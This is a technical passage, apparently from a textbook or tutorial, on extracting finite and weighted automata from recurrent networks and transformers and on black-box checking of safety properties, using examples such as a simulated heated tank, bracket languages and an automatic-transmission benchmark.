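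Weiss and colleagues knew of this risk and added safeguards. They give the method one accepted word and one rejected word to try at every equivalence query, or let it try some random words before it accepts an automaton. They also make the first split of the hidden space deliberately fine, dividing it along about ten dimensions at once. For the tank, the first safeguard would need a word that sounds the alarm, which is what the analyst is trying to find. The random words in some of their experiments had at most ten symbols, too few for 21 heating steps.

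When Weiss and colleagues ran the method without the safeguards, it usually accepted automata with about two states, which agreed with their networks on only 54% to 75% of words. Even with the safeguards, the method once accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language in their 2018 experiments.

### What the partition method found

With the safeguards, the results were mostly good. Weiss and colleagues trained 180 networks on 30 random languages with five or ten states and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. In every group of networks with perfect test accuracy, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on every tested word, including random words of 1,000 symbols. In the worst-trained group, agreement was between 88% and 92%. These scores also come from sampled words, so they would not reflect a rare difference like the tank's alarm.

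Random sampling also recovered all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small, easy test languages, but it took about ten seconds for each, while the partition method took less than one second.

The difference was much larger for balanced brackets, a language in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. The alphabet also contained 26 letters that could appear anywhere, so random words rarely contained nested pairs. Weiss and colleagues trained two common types of recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM, and gave each method 400 seconds. For random sampling, they tried up to 1,000 words of each length.

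| Network | Method | Deepest nesting learned | Agreement with network on training words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Partition | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random sampling | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Partition | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random sampling | 3 | 94.19% |

Most of the partition method's counterexamples were nested one level deeper than the previous one, and it found each of them within 14 seconds. Random sampling took almost four minutes to find its last counterexample for the LSTM. The partition method also found an unbalanced word that the GRU accepted, even though the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training words correctly.

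A network trained to recognize simple email addresses correctly classified all 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words. The partition method soon found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the example the researchers had supplied.

In another experiment, the network had to accept words in which the digits 1 to 5 appeared in order, with letters scattered among them. L\* proposed the correct automaton for this language after 9.5 seconds. The method kept searching and, 85 seconds later, found that the network also accepted "aca11". The automaton would have passed a test against the intended language, although it did not describe the network.

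The method becomes slow when a network has learned something complicated. For the email network, L\* had built an automaton with 134 states when time ran out, and it did little better than chance on the training words. In such cases, building hypotheses was a bigger obstacle than searching for counterexamples. In separate experiments with imperfectly trained networks, an equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds on average, while L\* sometimes spent several minutes building its next hypothesis.

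Wickramasinghe and colleagues replace the support vector machine with a simpler split. If two hidden vectors h₁ and h₂ need to be in different cells, the boundary is the plane halfway between them:

(h₂ − h₁) · (x − (h₁ + h₂)/2) = 0.

They tested this on 27 small languages, with one LSTM and one GRU for each. The extracted automata agreed with 25 of the LSTMs and 23 of the GRUs on every word of up to 15 symbols, or up to 10 for languages with three letters. But the search for counterexamples was limited to the length of the training words, so it could not have found the tank's alarm. It also stopped after ten seconds, or after more than ten splits without a counterexample. An automaton may therefore have been accepted only because the search reached one of these limits.

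### Random tests guided by the hypothesis

The bracket experiments compare the partition method with a weak form of random sampling, which ignores the hypothesis when choosing words. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues instead use model-guided conformance testing, which needs no access to the hidden vectors, in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*. Typically, each test consists of an access sequence from the hypothesis, followed by random symbols and a distinguishing suffix. The tests are a random sample from a W-method suite, so the random part can be longer than running the complete suite would allow.

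Brackets show why this helps. Suppose the hypothesis is correct up to depth three, but the network also accepts words nested four deep. Among all words of eight symbols, only "(((())))" exposes the difference. With an alphabet of 28 symbols, a uniform random draw produces that word about once in 378 billion tries. A guided test can take "(((" from the state cover and ")))" from the characterisation set, so it only has to draw the middle pair "()" at random, which happens once in 784 tries on average.

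When Muškardin and colleagues compared this approach with other extraction methods on recurrent networks, their tests found counterexamples to automata that the other methods had produced. Some of these exposed wrong generalisations by the network that the other method had missed. Access to hidden vectors therefore does not guarantee a better search. But guided tests depend on what the hypothesis already contains. For the one-state model of the tank, the only access sequence is the empty word, so the tests are no better than ordinary random ones.

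Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) used the same black-box approach in a competition whose models included transformers as well as recurrent networks. The partition method doesn't apply directly to a transformer, because a transformer has no fixed-size hidden vector that carries the whole history from one step to the next. Tests that use only inputs and outputs still work.

They also found that the amount of testing depends on the learner, comparing L\* with KV, Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm, which sorts states with a discrimination tree as TTT does. KV needs n rounds to learn a DFA with n states, while L\* usually needs fewer and depends less on the tests. With Angluin's formula and both parameters at 0.0005, 21 rounds could require up to about 640,000 tests, compared with about 35,000 for two rounds. Fewer tests are needed if old counterexamples also refute some of the new hypotheses.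 KV has an advantage when no finite automaton fits the network, because its small steps make it easy to stop early with a simple model.

### Choosing a test

Every counterexample is genuine however the engineer finds it, so the engineer can combine several methods. The easiest first step is to test a few words chosen to reflect how the system works. If the simulator models something that fills up, heats up or wears out, the engineer can repeat each input symbol several hundred times. On the 21-level tank, the first word that repeats h reaches the alarm.

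Random sampling is most useful when the engineer can draw words from the intended use, for example by running the policy in the simulator from many starting conditions. The PAC guarantee then applies to the kind of words that occur in practice, and it doesn't require a bound on the number of states. Uniformly random words are easier to produce but a poor choice if important behaviour depends on a long, specific sequence.

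A complete W-method suite with k = 1 or 2 is practical to run if the alphabet and the hypothesis are small. It is a good way to check that no transition leads to the wrong known state and that no undiscovered state lies one or two steps beyond the known ones. For larger alphabets, or to find states further away, guided random tests are more practical, though they are not complete.

The partition method is worth adding if the system is a recurrent network, its hidden vectors are available and its behaviour has a nested or ordered structure that random words rarely reach. The method can find counterexamples, but its acceptance of an automaton does not prove that the automaton is correct. If the engineer is checking one particular property, such as whether the alarm can sound, a robustness-guided search can also steer the inputs towards a violation.

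When all of these searches fail, the engineer can run Angluin's test on the surviving hypothesis with fresh words and record ε, δ, the test distribution and the word lengths. The error can depend on the lengths, which are easy to overlook. For the one-state model of the tank, the error is exactly zero on uniform words of 20 symbols and about 6% on those of 100 symbols.

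## Networks that are not finite-state machines

L\*, TTT and L# are guaranteed to terminate only if the system being learned has finitely many states. A network that matches brackets, counts events or keeps a running total may need a new state for each additional nesting level, event or total. Any finite automaton learned from it is then an approximation, even if every query is answered correctly.

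### Why brackets need infinitely many states

Suppose a network accepts exactly the balanced words made of "(" and ")". It accepts "(((" followed by ")))", but rejects "((((" followed by ")))" because one bracket is left open. Similarly, for any two different numbers of opening brackets, there is a continuation that the network accepts after one and rejects after the other. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, an automaton that accepts the same words needs a separate state for each number of opening brackets, so it can't be finite.

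A simulator can behave the same way. For example, a simulated water tank might have no upper limit and sound an alarm when someone drains it while it is empty. Predicting the alarm then requires knowing the exact level, which can be any whole number.

A finite automaton can still be correct up to a chosen depth. For depth d it needs d + 2 states, one for each depth from 0 to d and one that rejects everything else. L\* can work through these automata one after another and never finish. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) contrasts the automaton for depth four with a pushdown automaton, which has a stack as extra memory and handles every depth.

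For bracket strings of up to 20 symbols, 12 states are enough, because the automaton only has to count the unclosed brackets. Palindromes require more states. A palindrome reads the same in both directions, so after the first half the automaton has to remember every letter. To classify all words of up to 20 letters from {a, b} correctly, it needs at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and every two additional letters double that minimum.

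### Capacity, training and length

The claim that a network is not a finite-state machine can be about its architecture, the trained network, or its behaviour on words of limited length.

An architecture is not finite-state if some choice of weights gives it behaviour with infinitely many states. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, points out that recurrent networks are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation with suitable weights. Therefore, no single limit on the number of L\* rounds holds for all of them. The proofs of Turing-completeness assume unlimited numerical precision.

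A trained network may use little of this capacity. One network that Weiss and colleagues trained on brackets accepted an unbalanced word, so it had learned a different language, which may or may not be regular.

Every deterministic network can be matched by a finite-state machine on words up to a fixed length, because there are only finitely many such words and an automaton can store the network's answers in a tree. Agreement up to some length is therefore no evidence that the two agree on longer words. For example, the 12-state automaton for brackets agrees with a perfect network on all words of up to 21 symbols but fails on a word of 22 symbols.

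### The limit set by finite memory

Engineers sometimes reply that every network on a real computer is finite-state, which is true of recurrent networks. A hidden vector of 100 single-precision numbers has 3,200 bits, so it can take at most 2³²⁰⁰ values, or about 10⁹⁶³. With exact answers to its queries, L\* would eventually stop, but the only guarantee is that it would need fewer than 2³²⁰⁰ counterexamples.

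The practical limit depends on how the network stores its count. If one hidden unit adds 1 for each opening bracket, the count stays correct in single precision up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, where adding 1 no longer changes the number. If the network instead stores the order of two kinds of bracket in the binary digits of one unit, it runs out of digits after about two dozen brackets. No realistic test would reveal the first limit, but a test of 50 symbols could reveal the second. An engineer cannot tell which case applies from the number of hidden units.

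For transformers the reply is weaker still, because their memory grows with the word and only the maximum input length limits it.

### What the engineer sees

When a network counts, the hypotheses grow with every counterexample and the counterexamples get longer, as in Weiss and colleagues' bracket experiments.

A learner that relies on random tests may also stop too early. In *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, Zuurmond (2024) trained one recurrent network on palindromes and another on words made of a's followed by the same number of b's, both to about 99% accuracy. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, L\* stopped after 96 equivalence queries for the palindromes and 31 for the other language. The final hypotheses had passed 6,954 and 2,449 random tests, respectively, but they were generally right only on short words and rejected most of the longer ones.

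With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, L\* did not stop within the five-minute time limit. The automata for palindromes became unreliable at about 11 letters, and running L\* for longer than 50 seconds made almost no difference. Zuurmond suggests that the language or the training data could be responsible. The doubling described above supports the language as the explanation, since each small gain in length requires twice as many states.

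These symptoms do not prove that a network has infinitely many states. Hypotheses for the 21-level tank could also grow for a while before stopping at 21, and a badly trained network can produce large automata. For some networks, the partition method of Weiss and colleagues built automata with more than 30,000 states. If each new hypothesis repeats the same pattern one level deeper, the network is probably counting. Irregular growth suggests that it has learned many exceptions.

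### Capping the learner

The simplest remedy is to stop the learner when its automaton reaches a chosen size. In *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, Mayr describes Bounded-L\*, an algorithm that extends work by Mayr and Yovine (2018). The user sets a maximum number of states and a maximum query length. If the learner reaches either limit, it returns its latest automaton, even though that automaton has failed an equivalence test.

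The failed test still contains useful information. If k of the r test words expose a difference, then with confidence 1 − δ the automaton's error on the test distribution is at most

ε\* = (ln C(r, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (r − k),

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from r. With 5 differences in 199 words and δ = 0.05, the bound is 12.7%. This is cautious, as an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives about 5%.

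In one experiment, Mayr trained a network on a small regular language, but it misclassified 43% of the test words. Bounded-L\* ran on the network 20 times with a cap of ten states and reached the cap every time. The runs produced six different automata, which exceeded the cap, with 11 to 13 states, because the algorithm checks it only after building a hypothesis. These automata disagreed with the network on less than 5% of random words. A small automaton can describe a network well even if the network has failed at its task, though the differences between runs are a reason to be cautious about interpreting individual states.

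Capping the number of states also limits overfitting. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) uses a bound on the VC dimension, which measures how many arbitrary labels a class of models can fit. For automata with at most n states over an alphabet Σ, the VC dimension grows no faster than |Σ| n log n. The number of random words needed to compare such automata reliably therefore depends on the cap, not on the network's complexity.

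For a fixed test distribution, there is always an automaton that meets the chosen ε, because some finite set of words has a total probability of at least 1 − ε and a tree can store the answers for that set. But the tree may be far too large to build, so Mayr's warning that there may be no such automaton holds in practice.

If the alphabet is small, an engineer can instead check every word up to a stated length, including rare ones. For the tank's two-symbol alphabet, that length could be 21 symbols. For the 28-symbol alphabet that Weiss and colleagues used for brackets, the same effort covers only words of up to four symbols.

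### Weighted automata

Another remedy is to learn a richer kind of model. The register and lattice automata described earlier deal with unlimited data values, but counting needs unlimited memory. A weighted automaton has this because it stores a vector of real numbers, whose length is its number of states. For a word w₁…wₙ, it computes

f(w₁…wₙ) = α₀ᵀ A(w₁) … A(wₙ) α∞,

where α₀ is the initial vector, A(wᵢ) is the matrix for the i-th symbol, and α∞ turns the final vector into one number.

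Two states are enough to count brackets without limit. The vector starts as (1, 0). Each "(" adds the first entry to the second, and each ")" subtracts the first entry from the second, so the second entry is always the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones.

Spectral learning can find such an automaton from a network's outputs. It uses the Hankel matrix, which has a row for every prefix u, a column for every suffix v, and the value f(uv) where they meet. *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning* (Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, 2025) gives the underlying theorem that a weighted automaton can compute f exactly if and only if this matrix has finite rank, and that the rank is then the smallest possible number of states. For the bracket count, a block with two prefixes and two suffixes already has rank 2.

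| Prefix | Empty suffix | Suffix "(" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 1 |
| "(" | 1 | 2 |

For each symbol, the learner fills one more block, with that symbol inserted between prefix and suffix, and then computes the matrices by linear algebra. Eight short words determine the whole counter, provided that the full matrix has rank 2. If the outputs are only approximately low-rank, the learner uses a singular value decomposition to split the block into components and keeps the largest ones.

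For a weighted automaton to be exact, the network must output the count itself. If it returns only 1 for balanced words and 0 for others, the prefixes "(", "((", … and the suffixes ")", "))", … give an identity matrix of unlimited size, so the rank is infinite and no weighted automaton is exact. An engineer who suspects that a simulator is counting should therefore record its real-valued outputs before the mapper applies a threshold.

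The learner must also choose prefixes and suffixes and look for counterexamples. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* uses regression on the network's hidden vectors to decide which words to test first. Wickramasinghe and colleagues propose using a partition of the hidden space to help find counterexamples, then adding prefixes and suffixes from them. They have not yet implemented the method.

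Automata are harder to extract from networks trained on natural language. In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) report that exact learning does not scale to natural language, while methods that build the automaton piece by piece lose precision. They attribute much of this loss to transitions missing from the extracted automaton and add a way to fill them in.

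### Approximating a transformer up to a stated length

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) extends spectral learning to a simplified transformer with one attention layer. Attention computes a weighted average over all symbols so far, with weights that depend on the current symbol. A recurrent network can compute this average step by step if it stores the total weight and the average so far. The weights depend on the word's last symbol, which the network has not yet read, but because the simplified transformer ignores positions, the network can keep a separate average for each possible last symbol.

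Agarwal and colleagues then build a Hankel matrix from all prefixes and suffixes of up to θ symbols. If its rank is r, a weighted automaton with r states is exact on every word of up to θ symbols. If the learner keeps fewer components, the error depends on the size of the components it leaves out. This guarantee does not cover longer words, and the overall error stays small only if those words are rare.

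With two symbols and θ = 10, the matrix has 2,047 rows and about 4.2 million entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even θ = 2 requires about 2.5 billion rows. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and have not applied the method to a real transformer. The exact guarantee covers only words for which the matrix already contains the network's output. The automaton makes this information compact and easier to analyse.

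Some evidence suggests that large language models have a related low-rank structure. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) studies a matrix indexed by histories and futures, whose entries are logits, the scores from which a model computes next-token probabilities. If the matrix's components shrink quickly enough, a fixed rank suffices for a given accuracy at any length, but if they shrink too slowly, the required rank grows exponentially with length.

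*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) reports that many modern models have approximately low rank in this sense and gives measurements for one, OLMo2-1b. A low logit rank does not directly provide a weighted automaton, because turning logits into probabilities can change the rank. The definition averages the error over text the model is likely to produce, so the approximation may be poor for rare histories.

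### Tree automata

An automaton that reads trees can represent nested structures exactly. The engineer first declares which symbols open a nested part, which close one and which do neither. Each opening symbol becomes a node with two branches, one for the contents of the brackets and one for the matching closing symbol and everything after it. The tree automaton works from the leaves to the root and gives each node one of finitely many states, based on the node's symbol and the states of its branches. The tree's structure records the nesting, so two states are enough to recognize balanced brackets of any depth.

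da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, learn such automata with a version of L\* for trees and replace the equivalence query with Angluin's test on random trees. An earlier method, VPL\*, searched the hidden vectors of a recurrent network for counterexamples. The new one needs only the network's decisions, so it also works for transformers. On 15 artificial languages with nested structure, it stopped with automata of one to four states.

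VPL\* treats every badly formed word as rejected without running the network on it. When da Silva and Yovine kept this rule for a transformer trained on balanced brackets, the learner produced the correct two-rule grammar after 136 queries. When they let the learner query badly formed words too, the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001. The learner chose the queries, and different trees can represent the same word, so this fraction is not an error rate. Still, model checking the two-rule grammar would have led to the false conclusion that the network never accepts an unbalanced word.

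Tree automata also require each symbol's role to be clear in advance, so they don't solve the palindrome problem, where the same letter must be stored in the first half and compared in the second.

### When training produces a finite machine

Some networks do become finite-state during training. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* examines a recurrent network with 100 units that learned to report whether a binary word contains an odd number of ones (parity). It was trained on all words of up to ten symbols. After each pass through the data, the researchers extracted an automaton by treating every distinct hidden vector as a state.

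The automaton first grew into a complete tree that fitted the training words. When the training error reached zero, hidden vectors began to coincide, and the automaton became finite. The network then also gave correct answers on much longer words. The researchers tested words of up to 10,000 symbols.

They attribute the mergers to the network's continuity. If two histories require the same outputs and the network already handles one of them correctly, moving the other's hidden vector closer to that one's reduces the error. All 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged agreed on every possible future output. In their mathematical model, mergers also require enough data, small initial weights and sufficiently long histories, so some redundant states for short histories can remain.

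The training words for brackets have at most ten symbols, so none that reaches depth six or more is balanced. The training data therefore don't distinguish these depths, and under the model their hidden vectors could merge as well. The network would then be a finite-state machine that handles five levels of nesting and fails on the sixth.

An engineer who controls a network's training can encourage finite-state behaviour. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, add a penalty that limits how much each update can stretch the differences between hidden vectors, so small differences tend to fade instead of building up. They group the vectors into the states of a transducer, a finite-state machine that rewrites one string as another. They used simple recurrent networks because earlier work had found gated ones, such as LSTMs, harder to convert. For word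 forms in Akan, a language of Ghana, the transducer was 97.5% accurate, compared with 61.5% for the better of two classical algorithms. These scores measure performance on the task, not how closely the transducer matches the network.

### Mixed results for transformers

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, train a recurrent network to imitate a transformer's answers and its final internal vector. They then extract a DFA from the recurrent network with the partition method. They test this on 16 regular languages with BERT, a transformer that processes all symbols of a word together.

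BERT learned 11 of the languages. For eight of these, the DFA agreed with BERT on every test word, and for the other three, agreement was between 95% and 99%. For four of the languages that BERT failed to learn, agreement was only 69% to 76%.

The fifth was parity, on which BERT did no better than guessing, but the DFA still agreed with BERT on 99.6% of words. BERT probably gave almost every word the same answer, which an automaton with one state can reproduce. The recurrent network between BERT and the DFA agreed with BERT on only 49.9% of words, so the DFA's close match can't come from the network imitating BERT accurately.

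The automata extracted for languages that were difficult for BERT had around 30 states, although the languages need fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT memorises sequences, but where agreement is only about 70%, the extra states may come from the imitating network or from the extraction.

Theory partly explains the failure on parity. Agarwal and colleagues cite a proof that transformers with an idealised form of attention recognise exactly the star-free languages, a class of regular languages that excludes parity. But the class also excludes the language of words with an even number of a's and no other letters, which BERT learned perfectly, so the idealised result does not reliably predict what a particular transformer will do.

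### Kolen's objection

John Kolen, in *Fool's Gold* (1994), questioned whether extracted states exist in the network at all. A recurrent network's state moves through a continuous space, and the observer decides how to divide that space. Suppose the hidden vector moves around a circle by a fixed angle at each step. Dividing the circle into halves gives a different machine from dividing it into thirds, even though both come from the same network.

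This is a serious problem for methods that divide the hidden space in advance. Weiss and colleagues tried one that splits every dimension in two, giving 2⁵⁰ cells for their smallest networks. After 1,000 seconds it had produced only incomplete automata, often with more than 60,000 states. Their own method took at most 30 seconds on the same networks.

Query learning answers much of the objection, because each state it finds reflects a real difference in the network's outputs. The parity study did not divide the space in advance either. Its states were hidden vectors that had come to coincide. Ginn and colleagues also cite Casey's 1996 proof that if a recurrent network robustly models a regular language, its hidden space must be organised to match the language's automaton.

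Experiments give qualified support. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) found that extraction was relatively stable and that the extracted automata could stay accurate on long words, but it also obtained incorrect automata from networks with perfect test scores. *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) compared hidden vectors with the states of the correct minimal DFA, which had up to 14 states. It let several DFA states count as one, so it measured a looser correspondence than an exact match.

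The Myhill–Nerode classes still depend on the alphabets, thresholds and sampling period that the engineer chooses for the mapper. If the network is not finite-state, the number of states in the learned automaton also depends on when the learner stops. For example, the bracket automata of Weiss and colleagues stopped at a depth of eight partly because the experiment had a time limit.

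## Checking a safety property while learning

An engineer often needs to answer one question about a network, such as whether a simulated tank can ever sound its alarm. Learning a complete automaton before model checking it can take hours, most of them spent on behaviour that doesn't affect the alarm. Black-box checking instead model checks every hypothesis, including the crude early ones, and uses the result to choose what to run on the network next.

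Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the method in 1999. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Beyond Pass/Fail*, count the 1999 paper among the founding works of learning-based testing, the wider field of test methods that build a model during testing.

### The loop

1. Run output queries until the learner has a hypothesis.
2. Model check the property on the hypothesis.
3. If the hypothesis violates the property, take the input sequence that the model checker returns and run it on the system. If the system violates the property too, report the sequence and stop.
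4. If the system does not violate it, the counterexample is spurious. The system's outputs must then differ from the predicted ones, so the sequence refutes the hypothesis. Give it to the learner and return to step 1.
5. If the hypothesis satisfies the property, test whether it is equivalent to the system. Give any difference to the learner and return to step 1. If the tests find none, report that the property holds.

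The heated tank with three states, this time starting at 40 degrees, gives an example of step 4. The property is that after two cooling steps in a row, the alarm stays silent for the next two steps. L\* tries h and c in each state it reaches and distinguishes only two kinds of behaviour, because heating sounds the alarm at 40 degrees but not at 20 or 30. Its first hypothesis merges 20 and 30 degrees into one state, from which a single heating step leads back to 40.

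In this hypothesis, the sequence cchh violates the property. The same inputs take the tank from 40 degrees to 30, 20, 30 and 40, and the output is "ok" every time. This run refutes the hypothesis, and the suffix hh separates 20 degrees from 30. The next hypothesis has all three states and satisfies the property, so the loop now needs an equivalence test for the first time.

A reported violation is a stronger verdict than a report that none was found. It is certain even if the hypothesis was poor, because it is a run of the system itself that anyone can repeat. This certainty applies only to the system that was run, so a violation in a simulator may come from a training error and not occur in the real plant.

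The verdict "holds" is only as reliable as the equivalence test in step 5. On the 21-level tank, the model checker finds no violation to replay in the first hypothesis, so the verdict depends entirely on the test. The original method used the W-method for this test, which makes the verdict a proof if the system has no more states than the engineer assumed. Waga notes that such assumptions fail for most physical systems and uses the loop only to look for violations.

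The loop also needs a safety property, meaning one whose violation shows up after finitely many steps. A finite run is enough to show that an alarm sounded, but not that a tank will never cool down again.

### Recurrent networks

Khmelnitsky and colleagues adapted the loop to recurrent networks that accept or reject words, and called the result property-directed verification. The property is a DFA that accepts every word the network is allowed to accept. A violation is a word that the network accepts and the DFA rejects. For a network that recognises XML documents, the DFA could require a closing tag somewhere after each opening tag. No DFA can recognise exactly the set of valid documents, but a DFA can check this weaker condition. To look for words that the network wrongly rejects, the engineer swaps accepting and rejecting in both the network's answers and the property.

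The equivalence test looks only for words that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. This is enough if the hypothesis accepts only words that the property allows, because it then rejects every forbidden word that the network accepts. If the words the test looks for have a total probability below ε, so do the violations. When the method reports that the property holds, this bound is correct with probability at least 1 − δ for the chosen test distribution.

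To test the method, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states and trained an LSTM network on the language of each. They then turned some of the DFAs' rejecting states into accepting ones, which gave 138 properties. Each property allows every word in the language its network was trained on, so any violation is an error in the network.

The experiments compared the method with two simpler ones. Sampling runs random words on the network and checks each against the property. Extraction learns an automaton with L\* and random tests, and model checks it only after learning ends. All three had ten minutes per property, with ε and δ set to 0.0005.

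| Method | Properties with a violation found | Average time | Average length of violating word | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |
| Extraction first | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |

The clearest contrast was with extraction, whose final automata averaged 319 states, compared with 26 for the property-directed method. Extraction used most of its time on detail the property didn't require. A rough automaton was enough to point to a possible mistake, and the replay showed whether the mistake was real.

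Sampling is a stronger alternative. It was slower and its violating words were ten times as long, but it found violations of 13 more properties than the property-directed method did. The violations that the property-directed method missed don't contradict its guarantee, which permits violations with a total probability below 0.0005, and some runs may have reached the time limit. An engineer who wants to find as many faults as possible has good reason to run both methods.

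Anyone who reuses the sampling method should correct the number of words in the preprint. It prints ln(2/ε)/(2δ²), but Hoeffding's inequality, on which the proof relies, requires

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The slip is harmless in these experiments because the two parameters are equal. But with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the printed formula gives about 1,520 words, while the correct one gives about 1.8 million. If violations have a total probability of 0.001, a sample of 1,520 words would miss them all about 22% of the time, well above the permitted 5%.

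Even the correct number of words was too large to test in the experiments. With both parameters at 0.0005, it is about 16.6 million, which would take about an hour and a half at the average speed in the table. So where sampling found nothing within ten minutes, it had almost certainly tested too few words for its guarantee to hold. The property-directed method used Angluin's smaller count, which is enough when every test passes and the tester doesn't need to estimate an error rate.

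### Faults that repeat

The hypothesis can also help explain a violation. In one case, the network accepted the forbidden word abcee, and the letters abce formed a loop in the hypothesis. Khmelnitsky and colleagues built 100 words by repeating this loop 1 to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted all of them.

They automated this check. Their program takes every loop that starts at a state on the violating word's path, repeats it up to 100 times, and runs the resulting words on the network. It reports a repeating fault if more than 20 of these words are violations. It found one for 81 of the 109 violations. Random sampling doesn't offer comparable guidance, because a violating word of 111 letters doesn't show which part matters.

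A second experiment used recorded contacts between people in places such as hospitals, schools and offices. Seven networks learned to recognise chains of contacts in chronological order, where A meets B and B later meets C. The property required only that each person in the chain had met the next at some point. All three methods found a violation in every network. The property-directed method took 0.41 seconds on average and sampling took 0.48 seconds, while extraction took almost 11 minutes.

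The property-directed method needed only two-state hypotheses, and each violating word named just two people. From these words, Khmelnitsky and colleagues could see which contacts a network had wrongly learned. But the words were shorter than any of the training chains, which had between 5 and 15 people. They are real violations, but they show little about how the networks handle chains of ordinary length.

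### Measuring the distance to a violation

A yes-or-no property gives no indication of whether a test came close to a violation. Waga's tool FalCAuN uses signal temporal logic (STL), whose formulas compare real-valued signals with thresholds and combine the comparisons with words such as "or", "always" and "eventually". Each formula also has a number, its robustness, for every run:

- "y < c" has the value c − y, and "y > c" has the value y − c.
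- "Not φ" has the value of φ with the sign reversed.
- "φ or ψ" has the larger of the two values.
- "Always φ" has the smallest value that φ takes over time, and "eventually φ" the largest.

A run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. For "the speed is always below 120", a run that peaks at 112 has a robustness of 8, and one that peaks at 123 has a robustness of −3. Later values could change the robustness of an unfinished run, so FalCAuN computes an interval that covers every possible continuation and tries to lower its upper end. Once the upper end is negative, every continuation violates the formula.

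The loop uses robustness at step 5. If the hypothesis satisfies the property, any input that makes the system violate the property is also a counterexample to the hypothesis, so the equivalence test can focus on inputs with low robustness. FalCAuN can search for them in two ways. Hill climbing makes 60 copies of each current word, replaces one randomly chosen symbol in each copy, and keeps the five words with the lowest robustness. The genetic algorithm works with 150 words at a time and also combines parts of different words.

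This makes a large difference on the 21-level tank. Suppose the property is that the temperature stays below 39.5 degrees, and all test words have 21 symbols. Only three of the 2,097,152 possible words bring the tank to 40 degrees, so 6,000 uniformly random words have less than a 1% chance of including one of them.

With robustness, the search can approach 40 degrees in small steps. A word that peaks at 26 degrees has a robustness of 13.5. If the symbol after the peak is c, changing it to h raises the peak by one degree. If the peak comes at the very end, changing the last c to h raises it by one or two. Until the tank reaches 40 degrees, some single change always helps, so hill climbing can't get stuck. Each round runs 60 copies of each of five words, and the chance that all 300 runs miss every helpful change is less than 0.1%. At most about 20 rounds, or 6,000 runs, will almost always be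 enough. The alarm sounds if another heating step comes as soon as the tank reaches 40 degrees.

This works only because the formula includes the temperature. If it included only an alarm signal that jumps from 0 to 1, every silent run would have the same robustness, and the search would be no better than random. With a neural simulator, it may help to use the network's raw alarm value, taken before the mapper applies a threshold, because that value may start to rise before the alarm sounds. The engineer should check this first, since ordinary training doesn't ensure it.

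### The transmission benchmark

Waga tested FalCAuN on a model of a car's automatic transmission, a standard benchmark for tools that search for violations. The model takes throttle and brake as inputs and returns vehicle speed, engine speed and gear. The results show how well the search works on a simulated physical system with continuous signals. They may not carry over to neural simulators, because the model is built in Simulink and contains no neural network.

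The comparison covered 12 sets of formulas, with the formulas in each set differing only in their thresholds or time limits. The other tool, Breach, also lowers robustness but does not learn an automaton. The table shows five of the sets and gives the average number of violated formulas each method found over ten runs.

| Property (formulas in the set) | Random inputs only | Black-box checking, random tests | Black-box checking, genetic search | Breach |
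|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below a limit (9) | 5.7 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Speed in third gear stays above a limit (5) | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Speed is low until time 26 or high at time 28 (9) | 0.6 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Engine speed does not collapse within one step (6) | 2.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| A newly selected gear stays engaged (12) | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 |

On the other seven sets, the genetic search and Breach found the same number of violations. In the middle columns, for third gear and newly selected gears, random inputs alone found nothing, but black-box checking did as well with random tests as with the genetic search. Most of the gain on these sets therefore came from learning and model checking rather than from robustness. The genetic search mainly made the results more consistent. On two of the seven sets not shown, black-box checking with random tests sometimes missed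 violations that it always found with the genetic search.

Learning also saves time when there are many similar formulas, because the loop can reuse one automaton for all of them. For one type of formula, the genetic version took 3.5 minutes for a set of two and 3.2 minutes for a set of 18. Breach starts over with each formula, and its time rose from 3.1 to 12.5 minutes.

However, the two tools did not run under equal conditions. FalCAuN had four hours for each set and Breach had 15 minutes for each formula, so FalCAuN had more time on all five sets in the table. On the set that combines two speed limits, FalCAuN took 163 minutes on average to find its violations, while Breach found fewer in 22 minutes. Breach also searched a larger space because it could choose any throttle and brake values, whereas FalCAuN used only the extremes.

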